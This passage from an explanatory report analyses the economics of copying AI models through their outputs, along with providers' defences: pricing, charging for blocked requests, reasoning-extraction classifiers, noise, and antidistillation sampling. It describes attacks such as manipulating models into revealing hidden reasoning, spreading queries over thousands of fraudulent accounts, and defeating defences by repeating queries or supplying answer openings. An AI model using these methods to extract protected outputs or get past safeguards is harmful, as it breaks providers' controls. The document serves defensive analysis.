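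The formula assumes the copy is as good as the original. If the copy's extra mistakes cost the customer $0.0003 per use, the break-even point at $0.001 rises to 4.2 million uses. The copy also has to pay for itself before it goes out of date. A customer who expects a better model in six months would need about 14,400 uses a day to reach 2,625,000 in time.

Most importantly, the formula covers only two of the customer's options, paying this provider and copying its model. Suppose a company uses Claude Opus 5.5 to sort support tickets, with 1,000 tokens of input and 100 of output per ticket. Each ticket costs 0.6 cents. If the company could train a small model on 20,000 answers for another $5,000 and run it for 0.05 cents a ticket, copying would save money after about 930,000 tickets. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna would charge about 0.015 cents for the same ticket, less than the cost of running the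 copy. If Luna sorts tickets well enough, the company has no reason to copy Opus. A provider can sell a cheap small model of its own so that customers with simple tasks don't need to make one.

### When a rival sells the copy

A rival's calculation is different because the provider's price also affects what the rival can charge. Suppose it sells S uses of the copy at a fraction θ of the provider's price. Its profit is

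S(θp − c) − Qp − C = p(θS − Q) − cS − C

With S held fixed, raising p increases the rival's profit whenever θS is greater than Q. If θS is smaller than Q, the rival loses money at any price. So any rival that can make a profit would make more if the provider raised its price without losing sales.

With the costs in the image example, a rival that sells 5 million uses at 60% of the provider's price loses $100 when p is $0.001 and makes $2,800 when p is $0.002. In reality, some customers would buy less or go elsewhere after both prices doubled, but the rival would still be better off than at the lower price unless its sales fell by more than 58%, to below 2.1 million.

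Neither formula is based on data from real copiers, and both leave out the chance of detection and the cost of a lawsuit. The second also assumes that the rival can adjust its price as the provider's changes. If several rivals had copies, competition would push their prices towards the cost of serving the model, as it has for some models with published weights. The formulas can show whether a price change would encourage or discourage copying, but they can't predict how many copiers there will be.

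Cutting the price to deter copying can lose a provider more profit than the copying would. If serving a query costs the provider $0.0004, cutting the price from $0.002 to $0.001 reduces its margin per query from $0.0016 to $0.0006. Unless the lower price brings in new customers, the cut makes sense only if copying would otherwise take more than five-eighths of the provider's traffic.

### What a language model's answers cost

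For language models, the query bill can run into millions of dollars. The Interconnects estimate for the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns was 150 to 400 billion tokens, which would cost $1.5 million to $4 million at $10 per million tokens. The actual bill depends on the separate prices for new input, output and cached input, which is text the service has recently processed and stored for reuse. Cached input costs much less than the other two, and it may make up most of the tokens a coding agent uses, because the agent sends its earlier work back to the model at every step.

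eesel's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* gives the prices for Anthropic's Opus models from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 as $5 per million tokens of new input, $25 for output and $0.50 for cached input. Anthropic charges $0.20 for cached input to Opus 5.5 (otherwise $4 and $20) and the same rate for Fable 5.2 (otherwise $8 and $40). The table applies these prices to 150 and 400 billion tokens, under three assumptions about the mix.

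| Assumed mix of tokens | Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All output | $3.8–10 million | $3–8 million | $6–16 million |
| Half new input, half output | $2.3–6 million | $1.8–4.8 million | $3.6–9.6 million |
| 90% cached input, 5% new input, 5% output | $0.29–0.78 million | $0.21–0.55 million | $0.39–1.03 million |

The first column of prices is the most relevant to the campaigns Anthropic reported in February 2026, although Anthropic did not say which models the companies had used. The figures leave out a 25% surcharge for storing new input in the cache, which makes little difference here.

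The bottom row is cheap partly because the copier gets much less new text. Only 7.5 to 20 billion of the tokens are Claude's answers. At the older Opus prices, the copier pays $39 per million answer tokens instead of the listed $25, because it also pays each time the model reprocesses the conversation.

Even $16 million is only 0.4% of the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI estimated Anthropic spent on training in 2025. This comparison understates the cost of copying, because the copier also needs a capable model to start from and the computing power to train it further.

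A fairer comparison is between the bill and the cost of getting training data in other ways. Lambert writes in Interconnects that Olmo 3's developers used millions of chip-hours to generate synthetic data, relying on a government supercomputer and donated cloud credits. Two million hours at $2 each would cost $4 million, about as much as a mid-sized copying campaign. On these figures, buying answers from Claude isn't much cheaper than generating data on rented chips. A copier may still prefer Claude's answers because they are better than those from a model it can run itself. Lambert adds that paying for answers as needed is less risky than committing to a large cluster of chips.

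A provider would struggle to stop such a buyer by raising prices. Suppose 400 billion tokens of answers and other text save a rival $50 million in development. The average price would have to exceed $125 per million tokens before the purchase cost the rival more than it saved. That is five times the older Opus models' output price and 64 times their average price in the coding-agent example, so ordinary customers would leave long before prices rose that high.

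### Discounts, subscriptions and stolen payments

Copiers may pay less than list price. In October 2025 Anthropic offered half-price batch processing for requests that don't need an immediate answer, and its September 2026 price list has the same discount. A copier collecting training data can usually wait for answers, so the discount could cut the middle estimate for the older Opus models to between $1.1 million and $3 million. The discount is less useful for copying a coding agent's behaviour, because each step depends on the answer to the previous one.

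Volume discounts can remove the motive to copy for the provider's largest customers, who would otherwise gain most from copying. In the image example, suppose the provider charges $0.001 per query for a customer's first million queries and $0.0005 after that. A customer with 5 million uses pays $3,000, while copying the model and running the copy would cost $3,100. Without the discount, the customer would pay $5,000 and could save $1,900 by copying. The same discount also makes answers cheaper for a rival that buys millions of them to train a product.

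Flat subscriptions have a similar effect, because a copy saves money only if it lets the subscriber cancel. If the fee is $200 a month and running the copy would cost $20 a month, a subscriber who spends $2,000 making the copy needs about 11 months to recover that money. But if the $200 plan allows usage that would cost $2,000 at metered prices, a rival that uses the full allowance gets its training data for a tenth of the metered price.

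That makes it hard to work out what real copiers have spent. Lambert noted that Anthropic's February statement didn't specify whether the companies had used its metered service, its chat app or its coding tool, Claude Code. All the cost estimates above assume metered prices, so they could be much too high.

Free tiers can let a copier avoid paying altogether. If each new account came with 1,000 free queries, a copier could get 100,000 from 100 accounts. Anthropic found that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its programmes for educational users, security researchers and start-ups, and it tightened the checks on all three. Such programmes often include free or discounted use, so a provider has to weigh the new customers they bring in against the copying they subsidise.

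Falling prices let a rival buy a model's answers for less, but they can also make an investment in copying the model unprofitable. From Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, the price of new input and output fell by 20%, and the price of cached input fell by 60%. The average price for the coding-agent mix therefore fell by 29%, from $1.95 to $1.38 per million tokens.

The image customer who spends $2,200 to copy the model when queries cost $0.002 expects to break even after 1.22 million uses. If the provider then halves its price, the customer saves only $0.0008 per use and needs 2.75 million uses to recover the money. A provider known for regular price cuts may therefore discourage some customers from copying even before its next cut.

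List prices have no effect on a copier who pays with a stolen card. The cardholder is charged, and the provider may have to refund the money after paying to serve the queries. Anthropic's February statement mentions shared payment methods but not stolen cards, so it doesn't indicate how much stolen cards contributed to the campaigns it described.

The statement describes companies that resell access to Claude through networks of fraudulent accounts. A copier who buys from one pays the reseller's price, which could be above or below Anthropic's. Anyone who has collected answers can also sell them to several buyers, as the data vendors that supplied SenseTime presumably could. The provider is then paid at most once for answers that help train several rival models.

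### Charging for what an answer reveals

A uniform price charges the same for every query, although some queries help a copier far more than others. Economists have studied a related problem in the sale of data, called arbitrage, where a buyer can sometimes assemble an expensive product from cheaper ones. *Data Pricing in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Cong, Luo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a seller who adds random noise to answers from a database and charges less for noisier ones. An answer whose noise has a variance of 5 costs $5, and one with a variance of 1 costs $50. A buyer can get the more accurate answer for $25 by buying five of the $5 answers and averaging them.

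Chen, Koutris and Kumar (2018), in *Model-based Pricing for Machine Learning in a Data Marketplace*, worked out which prices prevent this. In their proposed market, a broker trains the best model it can, adds noise to the weights and sells the result, with more noise in the cheaper versions. Let x be 1 divided by the variance of the noise, and let P(x) be the price. Combining independent versions adds up their values of x, so the prices are free of arbitrage only if P never falls as x rises and

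P(x + y) ≤ P(x) + P(y)

for all x and y. In the database example, the cheap answer has x = 0.2 and the accurate one has x = 1, so the accurate one can cost no more than five times as much, or $25.

Those buyers receive a copy of the model itself, but the same reasoning applies to a hosted service, where the answers are the cheap products and the model is the expensive one. To prevent arbitrage, the queries needed to copy the model would have to cost at least as much as the copy is worth. This is unworkable for simple models. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to copy a logistic regression exactly, so if the model were worth $10,000, each query would have to cost about $244.

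Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Arbitrage-free Data Pricing* that conditions like Chen and colleagues' are too weak, because they only stop a buyer from reconstructing the expensive product exactly. A cheaper bundle can be a better buy without reproducing that product. Suppose a shop can buy a sales forecast for $500, or pay $100 each to learn whether sales will exceed 100 units and whether they will exceed 200. The two answers can't reproduce the forecast, but they are enough if the shop only has to choose between a small, medium and large order.

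A rival model is a similar substitute, since it can win customers without matching the original exactly. To account for this in its prices, a provider would need to know how each buyer wants to use the answers. Wu and colleagues prove that finding the most profitable arbitrage-free prices, even approximately, is computationally intractable in general. Their efficient method works when there are only a few kinds of buyer and a few actions to choose between, conditions that the customers of a general-purpose language model are unlikely to meet.

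Another approach is to measure how much each customer has learned. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) describes a monitor that does this for decision trees. It trains its own tree on each customer's queries and answers, then measures how much that tree reduces the entropy, or uncertainty, of the labels in a set of examples supplied by the model's owner. If half of the examples are approvals and half are refusals, the entropy is 1 bit. If the monitor's tree sorts them into two equal groups, each 90% pure, about 0.47 bits remain, a gain of 0.53 bits. If the owner's tree sorts them perfectly and gains the full bit, the monitor reports that the customer has extracted 53% of the model.

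Kesarwani and colleagues also tested a measure that takes less computation because it doesn't require training a tree for every customer. For each leaf of the owner's tree, the monitor records the lowest and highest value of each feature the customer has sent. These ranges define a box, and the monitor calculates how much of the leaf the box fills. This works because the leaves of such a tree are also boxes, so two queries at opposite corners reveal everything between them.

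They suggest that an owner could price each query according to how much the customer has already extracted, but they tested only the warnings, not the prices. The first method would also be hard to apply to a language model, because the provider would have to train an imitation of its own model for every customer it wanted to check.

### Making copiers do more work

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) proposes requiring computing time from customers instead of money. Before a customer can read an answer, their computer has to solve a puzzle. The server sends a string of characters, and the customer's computer tries different endings until a hash, a standard scrambling function, produces a binary number that starts with k zeros. This takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, so each extra zero doubles the work, but the server can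 check the solution with a single calculation.

The server makes the puzzles harder for customers whose queries seem to reveal more about the training data. To estimate how much each answer reveals, the provider trains up to 250 extra models on separate parts of its data and has them vote on each query. The more the models disagree, the more the answer reveals. The server adds up these estimates for each customer and compares the total with what an ordinary customer would have reached after the same number of queries. The time needed to solve the next puzzle doubles for about every 93 units of difference.

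The table shows the results for a model that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy.

| Source of the queries | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of a copy trained on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer with digit images | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 84 seconds | 98.4% |
| Copier with unrelated photographs | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 5.9 hours | 98.7% |
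| Copier with computer-generated images | 2 million | 4 hours | 77 hours | 95.2% |
| Copier with digit images, some left unlabelled | 8,000 | 59 seconds | 67 seconds | 99.5% |

The copier with unrelated photographs needed 289 times as long, while the ordinary customer needed 14% longer. But the copier with real digit images also needed only 14% longer, and it made the best copy of all. The server could not distinguish this copier from an ordinary customer because both sent the same kind of image. The puzzles in effect slow down anyone who sends unusual images, whatever their purpose. A real customer with unusual photographs would presumably be slowed down too, but the experiment assumed that ordinary customers' images always resemble the training data.

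The financial penalty is small. At $1 an hour for a rented computer, 5.9 hours costs about $6. The copier that relied on computer-generated images faced a penalty of about 34 days of computing when copying the CIFAR-10 classifier, but that would still cost only around $800. Unlike a higher fee, the puzzles bring the provider no income.

### Splitting queries across accounts

Any price that rises with a customer's past use gives a copier a reason to spread its queries over many accounts. If 100,000 queries cost more from one account than split evenly between two, the buyer saves money by opening a second account. In February 2026, Anthropic described one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A copier with that many accounts could send 100,000 queries at five per account, and no account would look like a heavy user.

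To detect collusion, Kesarwani and colleagues had their monitor look for the group of customers who together had learned most about the model. Checking every group of five among 1,000 customers would mean testing about 8 trillion combinations, so their faster method builds the group one customer at a time, always adding the one who contributes most. A high score does not prove collusion, because the combined queries of a few hundred honest customers could cover nearly the whole model. A provider that raised prices for every high-scoring group would therefore penalise customers who have no connection to each other.

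Dziedzic and colleagues suggest, as future work, pricing each query without regard to the customer's history, so that splitting the queries would save nothing. But many ordinary queries can add up to a good copy even if no single one reveals much, as the copier with real digit images showed.

### Charging for blocked requests

Anthropic has introduced a charge that depends on the request rather than the account's history. According to 许, on 24 September 2026 the company resumed charging for requests that a safeguard blocks, as long as that safeguard blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Anthropic's documentation lists three categories in which it charges for a refusal that comes before any output, including attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. The company bills these refusals at the model's normal rates and says the aim is to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards.

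In June, Anthropic had been more lenient. Developers could resend a blocked Fable request to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic gave them a credit so that they paid the cheaper cached rate for the second request.

Charging for refusals can raise a copier's costs far more than an ordinary price rise. Suppose a request for Fable 5.2's reasoning has 2,000 tokens of input, which cost 1.6 cents, and, if it succeeds, produces 2,000 tokens of output, which cost 8 cents. If Anthropic blocks 99 of every 100 attempts and doesn't charge for them, each successful answer costs 9.6 cents. If it charges for the input of blocked attempts, each successful answer costs $1.68, or 17.5 times as much, no matter how many accounts the copier opens.

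With a false-positive rate below 0.1%, an honest customer that spends $10,000 a month would typically pay less than $10 for wrongly blocked requests. 许 reports that Anthropic nevertheless acknowledged the cost to legitimate users who get caught. A provider with a less accurate safeguard would have more trouble justifying charging for blocked requests, because it would earn more from its own mistakes.

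The charge does nothing about answers that the safeguards let through. A rival that trains on ordinary answers pays the ordinary price for them.

### The provider's conflicting incentives

Copiers are paying customers, so a provider gives up income when it turns them away. 许 reports that Anthropic has lost a meaningful amount of revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers. The company gave no dollar figure. At Opus 5.5 prices, a trillion tokens would bring in about $1.4 million with the coding-agent mix, or $12 million if half the tokens were new input and half were output. Five trillion tokens at the higher rate would bring in $60 million, less than 0.4% of the $16.3 billion in revenue that Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026.

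Anthropic acknowledges that the incentives often favour doing nothing, because defences are expensive and distillers are paying customers. Suppose a rival wants to buy $4 million of answers, which would earn the provider a margin of $2 million. If each month of lead is worth $20 million, as in the earlier example, the provider should refuse the sale if doing so would delay the rival by more than three days.

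The three-day threshold is easy to meet if the rival has no other supplier. But if another company sells answers that are nearly as good, the rival may lose only a day by switching, and the provider would have given up $2 million for little benefit. Each provider might then reasonably accept the business, even though all of them would be better off if none did. According to 许, Anthropic urged other developers and hosting companies to adopt similar defences because distillers can otherwise move to a less protected model.

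The company that takes the payment may also be different from the one the copying harms. Anthropic found that the reseller networks sent some of their traffic through other companies' clouds. A cloud company presumably earns something on every query it sells, while most of the harm from a copied model falls on the developer. Contracts between the two could require the cloud company to share information about suspicious accounts or give up its income from them.

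PYMNTS's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Running 29 Million Fake Queries to Clone Claude* argues that a provider can fully prevent distillation only by restricting who has access, which conflicts with selling AI as a service. It suggests that laboratories may end up spending as much on access controls and identity checks as on training. That seems unlikely for a company that spends billions of dollars a year on training, but the conflict is real because every extra check delays or discourages some honest customers.

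The most drastic option is to stop selling metered access to the best models and offer them only inside the company's own products. Lambert considers this in Interconnects and doubts that any leading laboratory will do it soon, because selling access to developers is too important to the business. This option would also leave some exposure, since users of those products would still see the model's answers.

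## Limiting what each answer reveals

A provider that cannot make copying too expensive through its prices can still try to make each answer less useful to copiers. The least disruptive changes withhold numbers that many customers never look at. Other changes alter the answers themselves, which does more harm to honest customers.

### Rounding or withholding scores

Rounding has almost no downside for the provider, but it mainly hinders exact recovery of simple models. Reporting the spam filter's scores to two decimal places barely protected its weights. With one decimal place, the scores 0.2689, 0.4502 and 0.0474 become 0.3, 0.5 and 0.0. The first two now give b ≈ −0.85 and w₁ ≈ 0.85 instead of −1 and 0.8, and the third is unusable because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The copier can still reproduce the filter, but needs more messages to do so.

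Rounding also removes some of what a surrogate learns from scores. If the target rates a picture 98% cat, 1.5% dog and 0.5% lorry, rounding to one decimal place gives 1.0, 0.0 and 0.0, which reveals no more than the label. But honest customers can then no longer rank cases or set fine thresholds. For example, a shop can't send only payments with a fraud score above 0.97 to a human reviewer if the service reports 0.96 and 0.99 as the same number.

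In Tramèr and colleagues' tests, withholding scores altogether made simple models 50 to 100 times as expensive to recover. Withholding them may do much less against someone who trains a surrogate. In *Caliber*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) copied an image classifier twice, once from its scores and once from its labels alone, and both copies reached about 60.5% accuracy. They used 25,000 pictures from the same source as the target's training data. With fewer or less suitable pictures, the scores would probably have mattered more, as they did in Atli and colleagues' experiments.

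### Removing log-probabilities

If a provider stops returning a language model's log-probabilities, the model's last layer becomes more expensive to recover and the usual form of on-policy distillation becomes impossible. A competitor can still train its own model on the text of the answers, as before.

Libon and colleagues say many services stopped returning log-probabilities because of the risk of extraction, although OpenAI and Google have not given their reasons. Customers who used log-probabilities to judge how sure a model was can still ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears, but this is expensive. In the restaurant example, Gemini gave "negative" a probability of about 0.4%, so the word would appear about once in 250 answers, whereas a log-probability gave the customer that information with a single answer.

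### Hiding the reasoning

Hiding a model's reasoning trace makes it harder for a rival to learn the model's method, without changing the final answer users receive. Anthropic's student model scored 8.6 points lower when trained on summaries than on full traces. But a good summary may well let a copier reconstruct the reasoning approximately, and Javaheri and colleagues conclude from their reinforcement learning experiments that a defence that allows this is probably ineffective.

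O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise automated work. The reasoning trace often shows the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions, so without it a faulty process may run longer and do more damage. A summary preserves some of that warning only if the model that writes it includes the signs of trouble.

Hiding the reasoning trace also fails if the model can be led to repeat it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes operators who manipulated their exchanges with the model until it reproduced its protected reasoning. They did this without breaking the company's encryption or entering a database. OpenAI has since trained its models to resist such attempts and added safeguards around them. According to O'Shei, the attempts' success rate in an internal test fell from 54.0%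 with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's software now checks what the model sends to outside tools for leaked reasoning, and discards the hidden reasoning that follows any message a customer has edited.

If the 0.2% success rate held in real use, a copier who made a million attempts would still collect 2,000 traces, twice as many as the s1 researchers used. The attempts would cost money and might expose the copier's accounts, so this defence works best when the provider also watches for repeated failures.

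### Anthropic's reported reduction

Anthropic introduced a similar set of restrictions in the summer and autumn of 2026. 许 describes three parts:

- Accounts created after 31 August 2026 on Anthropic's developer service can't edit the earlier part of a conversation with Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Older models can't read newer models' reasoning, and only the organisation that made the original request can reuse reasoning from Sonnet 5.5.
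- Two stages of classifiers, which are programs that sort requests and answers, look for attempts to extract reasoning and block them. They run on Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1.
- Accounts that keep trying get tighter usage limits, and they pay for blocked requests.

In October 2026 Anthropic reported "early evidence" that its new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is 10 to 100 times lower than before. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so the reduction would look larger than it was if a copier found a method the company hadn't noticed.

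Even a real 99% cut in usable traces may leave a large rival with enough to distil a model. Anthropic counted 151 million exchanges with Claude by Alibaba between May and July. If every exchange had yielded a usable trace, a 99% cut would leave about 1.5 million, more than the roughly 800,000 examples DeepSeek needed to distil R1. The same cut would hurt a smaller campaign more, reducing the yield from DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in July to 121,000 traces.

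许 puts the classifiers' false-positive rate below 0.1%, close to that of the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. That is negligible for someone who asks a few questions a day, but a coding agent may make 200 requests in one task. If each request had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrongly blocked, the chance of at least one wrongful block would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Real errors probably cluster in a few kinds of work, so most customers would see fewer and some would see many more.

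Developers may also need to adjust programs that rewrite earlier messages during a conversation, according to an Anthropic support page. Legitimate programs do this, for example, to save tokens by replacing a long history with a short summary, to insert reminders for the model, or to change its available tools partway through.

The reported reduction covers only the first weeks, before copiers had much time to adapt. It also doesn't measure several uses of Claude that don't require its hidden reasoning. A rival can still train a model on Claude's ordinary answers or have Claude grade that model's work. The restriction on editing conversations doesn't apply to older accounts, which a copier might already hold.

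### Rewriting, spoiling and shortening answers

A provider can also change the text that customers receive. Libon and colleagues report that a March 2026 leak of the source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, revealed one such measure. In some sessions, Anthropic's service added descriptions of nonexistent tools to the hidden instructions, so a model trained on the transcripts would learn about tools it could never use.

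*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine ways of altering answers. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model (the teacher) answered 10,000 questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the altered answers. The copier used the simplest possible method, asking each question once and training on whatever came back. The table gives the most informative settings. Its last column is calculated from the harm to the teacher, which Jiang reports as a proportion.

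| Change to the answers | Student's maths | Student's coding | Student's conversation (out of 10) | Teacher's own maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78.4% |
| Another model rewords them freely | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 72.2% |
| 30% replaced by plausible wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 60.0% |
| Cut off after 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 68.2% |
| Working removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 12.6% |

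Rewording the answers did nothing to stop the student from learning, since a correct answer in other words is still a correct example. But it harmed customers who wanted code, because the rewording model introduced errors that lowered the teacher's coding score by 9% to 12%. Giving wrong answers harmed customers far more than it harmed the student. Removing the working was the only change that made a large difference, and that was only in mathematics. Jiang suggests that the student can still learn from code without the working because a program already contains its reasoning.

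The last row may be misleading. Jiang's procedure removes the working after the teacher has finished writing, so correct final answers should stay correct. A fall from 78.4% to 12.6% suggests that many final answers were also lost or made unreadable. If so, the student trained on damaged material, and the result overstates both the protection and the loss of accuracy from hiding the reasoning but keeping the answer, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

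The rows that show little effect are also hard to interpret, because Jiang's results leave out the student's scores before training. The student was already a capable model. If it could already solve about 65% of the mathematics problems, the teacher's answers had added almost nothing, and no defence could have shown much effect. The comparison is therefore good evidence that these changes harm customers, but weaker evidence that they fail to stop copying.

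### Antidistillation sampling

Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025, is more selective. It steers the teacher, as it writes, towards tokens that would make a student worse. Libon and colleagues set out how it works:

1. The provider picks a small "proxy student" to stand in for whatever model the copier will train. It calculates, once, the direction in which a small change to the proxy's weights would increase its errors fastest.
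2. Before the teacher writes each token, the provider runs two versions of the proxy, one with its weights moved slightly in that harmful direction and one with them moved slightly the opposite way.
3. For every candidate token, the provider compares the probabilities p₊ and p₋ that the two versions give it: Δ = (log p₊ − log p₋) / 2ε, where ε is the size of the move. If Δ is large and positive, learning to write that token would push the proxy towards more errors.
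4. The provider then chooses a token with probability proportional to p^(1/τ) × e^(λΔ). Here p is the teacher's own probability, τ is the usual setting for randomness, and λ is the strength of the defence. With λ = 0, the teacher writes as normal.

Suppose that τ is 1, the teacher gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and their values of λΔ are −0.5, 0 and 1. The new probabilities are 39%, 32% and 29%, so the third token is almost three times as likely as before. If the teacher's probabilities were instead 98%, 1.5% and 0.5%, the same values of λΔ would give 95%, 2% and 2%. The defence therefore changes the probabilities most when the teacher is unsure.

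On a set of school mathematics problems, the defence lowered the teacher's accuracy by about 20 percentage points, to 70%, and reduced the student's accuracy by about 40%. Raising the teacher's randomness until it was equally unreliable barely affected the student. However, few customers would pay for a service that got an extra fifth of its answers wrong, and the provider also has to run the proxy twice for every token.

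### How the verdict changed

Libon and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same models and the same 5,231 problems, changing only what the copier did. The original test assumed that the copier asked each question once and trained a student model on the raw text. At the stronger settings, that student did worse than it had before training, so a sensible copier would have discarded the answers.

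However, the altered answers contained obvious junk, and a simple clean-up on the copier's own machine removed much of it without extra queries or knowledge of the defence. The clean-up raised the student above its untrained score at every setting where the teacher still scored at least 70%.

More queries helped the copier further. At the three mildest of the five settings tested, two queries per problem were enough for the student model to almost reach the accuracy it would have had without the defence. At the stronger settings, Libon and colleagues gave the copier as many queries as an honest customer would need to get a correct answer by retrying, and the student again recovered almost completely, with its loss shrinking from 40% to a few percent.

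They then changed the interface to let the copier supply the opening of each answer. The student gained about 5 more percentage points at every query budget, and at the larger budgets it recovered almost fully at all five settings. A fixed opening makes the teacher's predictions of what comes next more confident, and the defence has little effect on confident predictions, as in the 98% example.

Anthropic removed this feature from Claude starting with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, while DeepSeek's service offers it. A provider that adopted antidistillation sampling and kept the feature would lose accuracy and get almost no protection in return. The experiment shows that the published 40% depended on a copier who made no effort to get around the defence. It covers only one defence, small models and one kind of problem, so it doesn't prove that every such method will fail.

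### Adding noise for suspected copiers

Wang and colleagues' Caliber alters the scores of suspicious accounts only, to avoid harming other customers. They assume the attacker has an ordinary account, doesn't know the target's architecture, and trains a surrogate on the scores collected from it. They also assume the provider suspects the account but isn't sure enough to close it.

Caliber adds random noise to the model's internal scores before they become probabilities. Choosing the amount is difficult because noise that hardly affects one model can ruin another. Wang and colleagues find the median gap S between the model's top two scores on a set of test inputs, then express the noise variance σ² as v = σ²/S². On this scale, accuracy falls along a similar S-shaped curve for every model they tried. A provider can pick a target, such as 85% of normal accuracy, and read the required noise from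 the curve. Measured accuracy was within about 1% of the target on average.

The table shows how well copies did when the suspected account's answers kept 95%, 85% or 75% of their normal accuracy. The image task had 100 categories, and the language models answered multiple-choice questions.

| Model | No noise | 95% | 85% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image target | 64.0% | 60.7% | 54.3% | 47.2% |
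| Copy with the same design | 61.0% | 59.5% | 55.1% | 50.2% |
| Language target, 7 billion parameters | 72.0% | 68.2% | 61.2% | 53.1% |
| Copy with 3 billion parameters (64.2% before training) | 67.8% | 67.9% | 65.7% | 62.9% |
| Copy with 1.5 billion parameters (59.0% before training) | 62.1% | 61.7% | 60.0% | 58.6% |

At the 75% setting, the two language students ended up slightly worse than they started, so the copier gained nothing from 12,042 queries. But an honest customer whom the provider wrongly flags loses more accuracy than a copier does, and may never learn why. The image target's answers lost 16.8 points of accuracy, while the copy lost only 10.8 because training on many examples averages out some of the noise.

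A copier can also repeat each query and average out the noise. On the image task, one query per picture gave a copy with 50.0% accuracy, four gave 56.9% and sixteen gave 60.4%, almost the same as without noise. In the earlier pricing example, sixteen times as many queries would raise the copier's bill from $100 to $1,600 and the break-even point from about 2.6 million uses to 4.5 million. The provider can stop exact repeats from averaging out the noise by always adding the same noise to the same input, which held the copy at 50.3% with sixteen queries per picture, but slightly different inputs would still get different noise.

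Caliber suits services that return scores, such as image classifiers and fraud filters. If a service returns only labels, noise has no effect until it makes some of them wrong. Wang and colleagues leave free-form text to future work, so the method doesn't yet offer much to chatbot providers.

### Giving many accounts the same luck

Javaheri and colleagues suggest that defences acting on whole batches of answers might do better than those acting on one answer at a time. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) propose a defence of this kind in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*. They consider a copier that concentrates on one skill and spreads its queries over many accounts, each resembling an ordinary customer's.

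A language model picks its tokens partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Normally every request gets a fresh seed. Under this defence, the provider groups questions by meaning, counts how many each account has asked in each group, and sets the seed from the group and the count. An account that asks three questions about fractions gets three unrelated seeds, so its answers are as good and as varied as before. But every account's third question about fractions gets the same seed, so a copier who puts the same question to the model through 50 accounts may receive one answer 50 times instead of 50 different ones.

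In the simplest case, where the model takes no input, K accounts making T requests each would collect only T distinct outputs instead of K × T. The usual bound on a student model's error would shrink in proportion to 1/√T instead of 1/√(KT), so with 50 accounts it would be about seven times larger. With real questions, the effect depends on how many groups the copier's questions fall into, and it weakens as the questions spread across more groups.

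Diao and colleagues tested the method with a large Qwen model as the teacher. They wrote ten versions of each question. To allow for mistakes in sorting, they gave versions in the same group the same seed 70% of the time.

| Test | Student | Before training | Ordinary answers | With the defence | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 36% |
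| School maths | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 26% |
| Competition maths | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 39% |
| Competition maths | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 19% |
| Coding | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 44% |

The students still kept between 56% and 81% of what they would have gained, so the method only handicaps the copier, but that is worthwhile if honest customers really lose nothing. It probably does much less against a copier who asks many different questions once each, since there are few repeated answers to take away. The teacher's reasoning mode was also off, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method protects long reasoning traces.

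An image experiment suggests that accurate sorting matters a lot. When 70% of the randomness was shared and 70% of requests were sorted correctly, the student's images were only slightly worse than normal, with a standard measure of their distance from real photographs rising from 8.5 to 9.2. When both percentages were 90%, the measure rose to 21.1.

Ordinary customers with one account shouldn't notice the defence. Researchers who test a model through many accounts would get answers that vary less than they think, and could draw wrong conclusions about how consistent the model is. Diao and colleagues recommend giving these researchers separate access without shared seeds.

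### Testing a restriction before relying on it

A provider can measure most of this itself, because it has its own model's outputs and can train students on them. It should collect answers under the current interface and under the proposed one, train identical students on each set, and score them on questions that neither set contains. It also needs each student's score before training. Here is what such a test might find for a student that starts at 40%:

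| How the tester copies | Current interface | Proposed interface |
|---|---|---|
| One query per question, raw text | 60% | 50% |
| Two queries per question, cleaned text | 61% | 57% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 66% | 65% |

The change removes half of the first copier's 20-point gain but only one point of the last copier's 26-point gain. A provider that ran only the first test would greatly overestimate how well the change works. Jiang correctly argues that a defence that fails against a naive copier will also fail against a better one, but success against a naive copier is only weak evidence that the defence will stop a better one.

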